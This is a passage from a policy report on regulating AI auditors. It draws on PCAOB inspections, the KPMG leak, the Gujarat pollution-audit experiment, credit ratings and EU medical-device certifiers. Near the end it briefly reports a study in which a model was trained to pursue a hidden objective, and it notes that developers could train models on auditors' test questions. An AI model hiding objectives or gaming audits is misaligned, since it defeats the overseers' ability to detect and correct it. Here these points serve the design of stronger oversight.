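| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four are known as the Big Four, and they audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. The four firms' combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

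George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculated that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and put the odds of a fall this large by chance at 1 in 14,000. Kramer suspects that the firms persuaded the PCAOB's new board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings. The board dated the four reports over nine weeks, rather than on a single day as in the year before, which would fit a series of private challenges.

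Kramer admits that this is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. Early results pointed to further improvement in 2025 while the previous acting chair was in office, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The Big Four's rate had also been as low as 12% in 2020, so it can change a lot in a few years. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps the drafts, the firms' objections and any SEC review secret. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after an auditor objected, without giving the details.

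### Whether inspection improves audits

Deficiency rates are a poor guide to the effect of inspection because inspectors change what they look for from year to year. Researchers have studied whether inspection changes the audits themselves, but this is hard in the United States because every auditor of public companies is subject to inspection, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need a PCAOB-registered auditor, but some governments refused to let American inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. It found no difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in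 clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their reported profits. This was true even in countries that already had an audit regulator. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but because the two groups were similar beforehand, this is fairly good evidence that inspections improve audits.

China was the most important country to refuse PCAOB inspections. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of Chinese companies if China kept inspectors out for long enough, and in 2022 China let them in. In their first inspections there, they found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. A regulator of AI auditors may face similar resistance over developers or auditors based abroad, and access to the American market would probably be its strongest source of leverage.

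In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2017, DeFond and Lennox studied how American audit firms responded to inspectors' criticism. Auditors must give an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness in a client's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. The study compared each firm's opinions over time from 2010 to 2013, allowing for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% where inspectors had found few faulty control audits (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% where they had found many (the 90th percentile).

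DeFond and Lennox tested whether auditors had simply become more cautious to please the inspectors. They found that criticised auditors became more likely to give adverse opinions specifically to clients whose accounts contained material misstatements. Fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that these firms did more work. The study is good evidence that inspection changes how auditors behave, although adverse opinions are only one part of audit quality.

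The pressure on auditors seems to come mostly from inside their firms. Bad inspection results hurt auditors' pay and promotion prospects, but earlier research that DeFond and Lennox cite found that American audit firms lose little business after a bad report. Publishing reports on AI auditors might therefore do little unless the regulator can also impose penalties.

### The stolen inspection lists

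The KPMG case shows how a firm can defeat inspection. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, who brought the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked the lists for the next two years. With the 2016 list in hand, senior partners ordered fresh reviews of the chosen audits while there was still time to improve the files. The scheme ended in 2017, after a partner who had received a tip reported it. KPMG dismissed those involved and in 2019 paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered its auditors' cheating on training exams. Several people pleaded guilty or were convicted, but prosecutors abandoned much of the criminal case after courts ruled that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws.

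Advance knowledge of an inspection changes how auditors work, even when they obtain it legitimately. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study of the checks that firms run on their own audits, found that teams could often predict which audits their firm would pick and worked harder on those. After a good rating, their effort fell back to its earlier level.

The same thing could happen in AI at two levels. An auditor that knew which of its audits the regulator would reopen could polish those files, and a developer that knew an auditor's test questions could train its model on them. A regulator would have to guard its plans, make some choices at random and restrict what its staff may do when they leave. Restricting departing staff is the hardest of these, because the regulator will want to hire people from the companies and auditors it oversees, and most will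 expect to go back.

### Why audits miss fraud

Even an honest auditor can miss fraud. Auditors test samples, get much of their evidence from the client, and offer "reasonable assurance" rather than a guarantee. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, employees 17% and journalists 13%.

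Wirecard, a German payments company, is the best-known recent audit failure. EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest set, because €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts could not be found and probably had never existed. The *Financial Times* had been questioning the company's business for years, and later reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether it held the money. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

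The PCAOB had no responsibility for Wirecard's audit, so the case is of little use for judging American inspections. But it shows what can happen when an auditor accepts evidence that the client has handled. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by relying on test logs that the developer had selected. Since employees expose more frauds than auditors do, an AI regulator should probably set up a protected channel for whistleblowers as well as a system of audits, as Sarbanes-Oxley did.

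### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. Supporters thought a separate body was wasteful, especially because it paid its leaders far more than the SEC paid its own. Opponents replied that the SEC would have to rebuild a specialist workforce and renegotiate agreements with foreign governments, including China's. The Senate removed the provision, and the PCAOB remained in place.

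The SEC then changed the PCAOB without a new law. It forced out the chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and by August 2026 it had replaced all but one of the board's members. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases about auditing in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026). The board cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and its members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

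The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 47 years at EY, according to CFO Dive. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that inspectors should concentrate on a firm's system of quality control and review individual audits mainly to check how the system works in practice. His example was Andersen, where people sometimes knew the right accounting answer but the firm had no reliable way to make sure it was adopted. The argument applies well to AI, since a developer's safety team may also find a problem but fail to delay the launch. But the law keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of quality control secret. Logothetis promised that the change in focus would not make reports less transparent.

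The PCAOB has also begun to prepare for AI. In November 2026 it created five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). At the same time, it was becoming less friendly to investors, as shown by its plan to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

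An AI regulator built on this model would be just as exposed to a change of government. Fixed terms give members little protection if the parent agency can remove them at will, and a compulsory fee does little to protect funding if that agency sets the budget. Congress could write some duties into the statute, as it did with the PCAOB's inspection timetable, which has continued through all these changes.

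### What AI does not yet have

The auditing profession was already mature when the PCAOB began supervising it. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accountants' existing auditing standards as its own interim rules and revised them gradually. Auditors also had detailed accounting rules to check a company's figures against. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, describe the standards for outside assessment of AI as "nascent". Developers usually grant assessors access through private contracts, and can heavily influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public sees. An AI regulator could therefore spend its first years writing standards before it had much to inspect auditors against.

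A regulator for AI auditors would be short of qualified people. Accountants study for years, pass a common exam and can lose their licences. The PCAOB could build a staff of more than 500 experienced inspectors because thousands of people already knew how to audit. AI auditors have no equivalent qualification. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels and in separate specialities, and letting small organisations combine their skills on one audit, which seems more realistic than expecting any single firm to understand pathogens, cybersecurity and corporate governance.

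The shortage of firms may be the hardest problem to fix. Hundreds of firms audit company finances, but only four can easily audit the largest companies, and this already limits what regulators dare to do. In 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, amid fears that a conviction would destroy the firm, as one had destroyed Arthur Andersen, and leave only three large audit firms. If only two or three organisations could audit a frontier developer, revoking the accreditation of one could leave some models with no auditor.

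## Who chooses and pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

The PCAOB's independence rules restrict what else an auditor may sell to a client, but the client still pays for the audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. They tested an alternative on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Credit rating agencies are a useful comparison because in the 1970s they switched from charging investors to charging the companies they rated.

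### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original scheme, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

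The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed a false report.

Audit prices suggested that these rules were not working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the board did not follow them up.

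### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a new system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random 233 of them under the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
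- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. Half of these "back-checks" took place within ten days of the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

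Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If the factories had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the law, the back-check readings would have clustered just below the limit too. Auditors were evidently making up passing results and choosing figures that would not attract attention.

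Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' readings for particles still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the plants that filed and those that did not, they estimated a fall of 19 points.

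About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' network, gives this as a 28% reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of heavy pollution.

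Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit. Better auditing of AI developers might have an equally limited effect if the regulator acted only on the most alarming results.

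### Which of the changes worked

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any of the three would have done much alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with a fixed fee. If nobody checked the readings, a randomly assigned auditor could take a bribe on top of the fee.

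The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during 2009, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the comparison group's did not. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, although the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at those plants at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had one of these surprise checks reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

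Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. This means the new system did not simply attract better auditors. All of these firms had the board's certification, so accreditation alone had not made them honest. An AI regulator that carefully vetted its auditors but let developers hire them could have the same problem.

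Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors.

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the factory pays a fixed price. J-PAL's account of the state-wide scheme mentions no back-checks or accuracy bonuses. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also refer to audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. Governments seem to find random assignment easier to adopt than back-checks,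 but the experiment provides no evidence that it works without them.

### Random inspections and chosen targets

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a second experiment by the same researchers in Gujarat, on the board's own inspections. Of 960 highly polluting plants, the researchers put 481 into a group that would receive extra inspections, and the board could not choose which plants in the group got them. Each plant in this group was due at least one inspection a year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each of the remaining quarters, or about three a year on average.

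Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that this more than doubled the rate of inspection, but the plants complied only slightly better. They suspected that the extra inspections were going to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Using a statistical model of the board's behaviour, they estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, so it could have chosen better with better information.

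Random back-checks of auditors helped, while random inspections of factories did little. This is probably because false readings were common, so a back-check had a good chance of catching one, and in the second year every inaccuracy could reduce the auditor's pay. A random factory visit was more likely to find a small violation that the board would not punish severely.

Random inspections can work better elsewhere. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied inspections that the US workplace safety agency had assigned at random. Each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries at the workplace over the next five years, but they estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets well.

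Officials who choose what to inspect can spare their friends or miss problems nobody suspects. There are few enough frontier developers for an AI regulator to inspect them all, but it would still have to choose which models, safety tests and internal uses to examine. It could make some of those choices by risk and others at random, as the PCAOB does when it selects audits to inspect.

### How issuers came to pay for credit ratings

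A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually on a scale from AAA down to D. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, counting only those from "nationally recognized" agencies. Other US regulators followed, and many banks, insurers and funds came to need these agencies' ratings, whether or not they trusted them.

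For about three decades the SEC recognised rating agencies by letter, without formal rules. Congress replaced this with a registration system in 2006. The statute required agencies to disclose their past performance, methods and conflicts of interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*, but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. The SEC approved the detailed rules in June 2007, as its *2017 Annual Report on NRSROs* (2017) notes, when the mortgage market was already in trouble.

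Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but cheap photocopying made it hard to stop people reading them without paying. Moody's began to charge the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between these dates to measure how charging issuers affected ratings. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so changes in the economy could not explain the result.

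When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. The average rise, about a fifth of a rating category, saved a typical issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

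This is strong evidence that issuers' money affected the ratings, but it does not prove the new ratings were less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. Jiang and colleagues measured how far the two agencies' ratings differed but did not test which agency better predicted defaults.

Charging investors creates a different conflict. An investor who already owns a bond does not want a downgrade, because it would reduce the bond's price. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings were biased by their investor client's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. AI assurance could have a similar problem if customers paid for it, because a company that has built its business around a model would not welcome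 bad news about that model.

### The failures of 2008 and the plan to assign agencies

Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave AAA ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. A small group of banks put together most of these deals. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, or adjust the mix of loans until the deal just qualified for AAA.

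The conflict of interest was one of several causes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies also had too few staff, checked the underlying information poorly and used outdated models. Even an honest agency would have made serious mistakes with a bad model of house prices. But research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that commercial pressure mattered. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

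In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a government-backed board choose the agency that gave each of these complex securities its first rating. His proposal resembled the random assignment of auditors then being tested in Gujarat. Congress weakened it in the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act required the SEC to study the idea first and then set up an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would be better (Inside Mortgage Finance, *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study*, 2012).

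The SEC asked for public comment in 2011 and reported to Congress in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the report considered an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended only a roundtable discussion. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never adopted an assignment system. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still issue about 95% of outstanding ratings.

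Some of the objections to the plan were reasonable. An agency that is guaranteed work has less reason to improve its methods, and investors might take the government's choice of agency as an endorsement of the rating. The government could reward agencies for accuracy, but well-rated bonds seldom default, so it might take years to find out which agencies were accurate.

### Choosing, paying and checking AI auditors

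Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all took the same kinds of measurement. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so a lottery might have only one or two entrants once the regulator had excluded those with ties to the company. But it mattered more in Gujarat that the factory could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor, and a regulator could achieve that by appointing the auditor itself.

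AI auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning takes a lot of time and effort, as in financial auditing, assignments could last longer than a year. An AI regulator might appoint an auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years. During that term, the developer could object to a conflict of interest but not to an unwelcome finding. The auditor might still become too friendly with the developer's staff, so another auditor should take over at the end of the term.

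Central payment would be easier to copy, and it matters more where there are few clients. Suppose an auditor works for two developers that pay $5 million each. If one leaves after a critical report, the auditor loses half its income. If a levy on all developers paid the auditor a fee set in advance, a critical report would not reduce its income. The fee would have to cover the specialists and computing power that a thorough audit needs, or auditors would do less thorough work, as they did in Gujarat. A central fund would make auditors depend on the regulator instead of developers, which could be a problem if a government wanted a favoured company to pass.

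Back-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their readings was suspicious. Two competent teams testing an AI model can reach different conclusions because one is better at drawing out what the model can do, or because the model changed between their tests. A regulator could require developers to keep an exact copy of each audited model, including its instructions and filters, and have a second team repeat a random selection of the tests. Repeating automated tests would be fairly cheap, but repeating a months-long trial with novices in a laboratory would not.

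Paying AI auditors according to how closely they agree with the second team would also be risky. When nobody knows the right answer, such a bonus could encourage auditors to guess what the second team will say and keep quiet about unusual findings.

A regulator could instead test auditors with problems it knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, this could mean giving an auditor a model with a planted flaw. If auditors could not tell which flaws the regulator had planted, they would have a reason to report every flaw they found. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model from outside, did not.

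## Private certifiers of medical devices in the European Union

Makers of pacemakers, hip joints and breast implants sold in the European Union choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. These auditors, called notified bodies, are private certifiers that a member state has designated to check products. No public authority approves most of these products before sale. The EU's AI Act uses the same arrangement for some AI systems. Device certifiers have been through a major scandal, a strict reform and a shortage, so their history is a good test of how strict accreditation can be before there are too few auditors.

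### How a device reaches the market

EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk. Makers of most class I devices, such as bandages, declare their own compliance with the law. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III must be certified by a notified body. The manufacturer may choose one from any member state, as long as the body is designated for that type of device.

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking products. For the riskiest devices, it also examines the design of the device itself. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

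A national authority designates each notified body, supervises it and can withdraw its designation. Until 2013, countries did this largely on their own, although a certificate from any notified body let a manufacturer sell throughout the EU. A manufacturer could therefore look for a lenient certifier in a country with weak supervision. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a certifier willing to approve it.

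### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, had a certificate for breast implants filled with a medical silicone gel. From late 2002, it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) estimated that up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 40,000 in the UK and 30,000 in France.

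PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard auditors were coming. The law allowed surprise visits, but Commission staff found that certifiers hardly ever made them.

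The French device regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures. An EU scientific committee later found no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants. By then French authorities had recommended removal as a precaution, and more than half of the French women with PIP implants had them taken out. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

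PIP's own records could have exposed the fraud years earlier. According to a 2023 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. The company deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but did not falsify its records of buying the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had reviewed the purchasing department and missed the discrepancy.

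In 2013 the Commission recommended that certifiers compare the quantity of crucial raw materials a manufacturer buys with the quantity of products it makes. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's computing records with the training runs and tests it has declared, and investigate further if a large amount of computing is unexplained.

### Whether the certifier was liable

PIP went into liquidation within days of its recall. Its insurance covered only €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Many women therefore sued TÜV Rheinland.

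One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her case through the German courts, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required of a certifier. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also ruled that the certifier's role was to protect patients, and left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

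National courts then reached opposite results. German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP deceived it and that a private certifier could not have detected the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) did accept in its *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients.

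In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence admitted claims from 13,456 women in 2021, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each of them €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), or about €40 million in total. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but set aside the damages, because the appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible from 2001, before the fraud began. It sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon. In 2024 the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

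The disagreement was largely about how suspicious a certifier had to be when the law did not list the checks it must make. An AI statute could avoid some of this disagreement by listing minimum checks, including some that the auditor must make even without grounds for suspicion. It should also specify whether people harmed by a model can sue the auditor. Liability would encourage careful work, but a catastrophic accident could cost far more than any audit firm could pay or insure against, so some firms might refuse to audit frontier developers.

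### Stricter rules for certifiers

The Commission and member states began to tighten supervision before they had a new law. From 2013, teams from the Commission and several countries joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies. By May 2014 they had covered 22 of the 23 countries that had notified bodies. Every assessment found failings, including major ones in about half of the countries. Common problems were missing evidence of staff qualifications and superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical data. Some notified bodies had to suspend or limit their work, and one lost its designation.

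Of the first 22 notified bodies assessed, only five had carried out unannounced audits. Another 14 had written the right to do so into their contracts or terms but had never used it. The Commission's 2013 recommendation made unannounced audits more common.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in May 2021, put stricter versions of these measures into law:

- Experts from the Commission and other member states must assess a certifier, together with its national authority, before it can be designated.
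- A certifier must have its own staff with the clinical and technical knowledge to judge the devices it certifies, and cannot simply rely on outside experts.
- It must audit each manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, testing samples or checking production.
- The same lead auditor should not normally audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

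Joint assessment addresses the problem of lenient countries because neighbouring governments have a reason to object to a weak certifier whose certificates are valid in their markets. An American AI regulator might need something similar if states accredited auditors separately but accepted each other's decisions. Even with joint assessment, the manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier.

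### Too few certifiers

Existing notified bodies had to apply for designation again under the Regulation. Roughly 80 existed before the PIP scandal, but only 18 had the new designation in 2020 and 25 in 2021, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association. The number reached 42 in 2023, and the European Commission counted 51 in December 2025. The work is concentrated in a few firms. At the end of 2025, two of the association's 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each under the new device and diagnostics rules, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

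The new rules also applied to devices already on sale, so manufacturers needed new certificates just as there were fewer certifiers to issue them. Certification commonly took more than a year. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reported that by February 2025 manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications under the Regulation and certifiers had issued 12,177 certificates. Certifiers had rejected only 650 applications, so most of the remaining applications were presumably still in progress. Manufacturers caused some of the delay, since many were poorly prepared.

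The Regulation started a year late because of the pandemic. Governments then postponed its deadlines because they feared that hospitals would run out of devices. Old certificates were due to expire by May 2024 at the latest, but in 2023 the EU extended the transition to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones, subject to conditions. It has also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests twice. Some high-risk devices could therefore remain on sale under the old rules more than 17 years after inspectors exposed PIP.

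The shortage thus undid some of the benefit of the stricter rules. Raising the standard for certifiers was reasonable given what the joint assessments had found, but it was a mistake to make thousands of manufacturers depend on the new certifiers before enough of them were ready. An AI regulator could start accrediting auditors a year or two before audits become compulsory, and require audits first for the most capable models.

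Europe has more than 38,000 makers of medical technology but only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a few good auditors might be enough for frontier AI. Delay would be a greater problem than it is for medical devices, because a frontier model could be obsolete by the end of a year-long audit. If too few auditors were available, a regulator would have to delay a release or waive the audit, and would face heavy pressure to waive it.

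### The reform proposed in December 2025

*Cost-savings* (2025), a European Commission staff paper published with a proposal to amend the Regulation, says the rules raised safety standards but also made devices more expensive to certify and less available. The proposal would remove the general time limit on certificates and replace full recertification with a lighter periodic review. A certifier with no concerns about a manufacturer would audit it every two years instead of every year. Relaxing the rules on clinical evidence alone would save an estimated €245 million a year.

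The proposal would also move some devices into lower risk classes. Many medical software products, including self-management apps for patients, could then avoid certification, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025). A separate draft regulation would harmonise certifiers' deadlines and price quotations, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*.

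The Commission also criticised holding unannounced audits on a fixed schedule. It thinks they add little when a manufacturer has a good record, and prefers audits that respond to signs of risk. This would save money, but PIP also had a good record with its certifier, and surprise visits are most useful when a company has hidden the signs of risk.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed the proposal as still before Parliament in March 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026), expected it to be adopted by summer 2026.

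### How the AI Act uses certifiers

The EU's 2024 AI Act borrows much of this system for "high-risk" AI. The category has two parts. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if existing law already requires an outside check. For example, a program that detects tumours in scans may need certification by a notified body under the medical device rules, and the same body would check its compliance with the AI Act.

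The second part is a list of sensitive uses. Developers may certify most of these systems themselves, including those that screen job applicants, grade students, score credit, assess claims for public benefits, manage critical infrastructure and assist judges. The developer must follow an internal procedure, keep technical documentation and declare that the system complies, but no outsider has to check the system before sale.

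Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions, are the main exception. Developers may certify these systems themselves only if they fully apply official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body must certify the system, or a public authority if the system is for police or immigration services. The certifier may examine the training data, run its own tests and, if other methods are not enough, inspect the model.

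Because of this exception, every developer of a biometric system has to hire a certifier if the standards are late, so demand rises just when certifiers have no standards to check against. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. When the Commission proposed a delay that November, member states had designated few AI certifiers, if any.

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had wanted the rules to start earlier if it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they do not ensure that certifiers will be ready.

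The delay gives certifiers more time to hire and train people but leaves the public without these protections for longer. The medical device proposal could reduce the certifiers' role further. Medical Device Network reported that the proposal would remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk category, leaving the device rules to cover their AI. General-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act, which does not require certification by a notified body.

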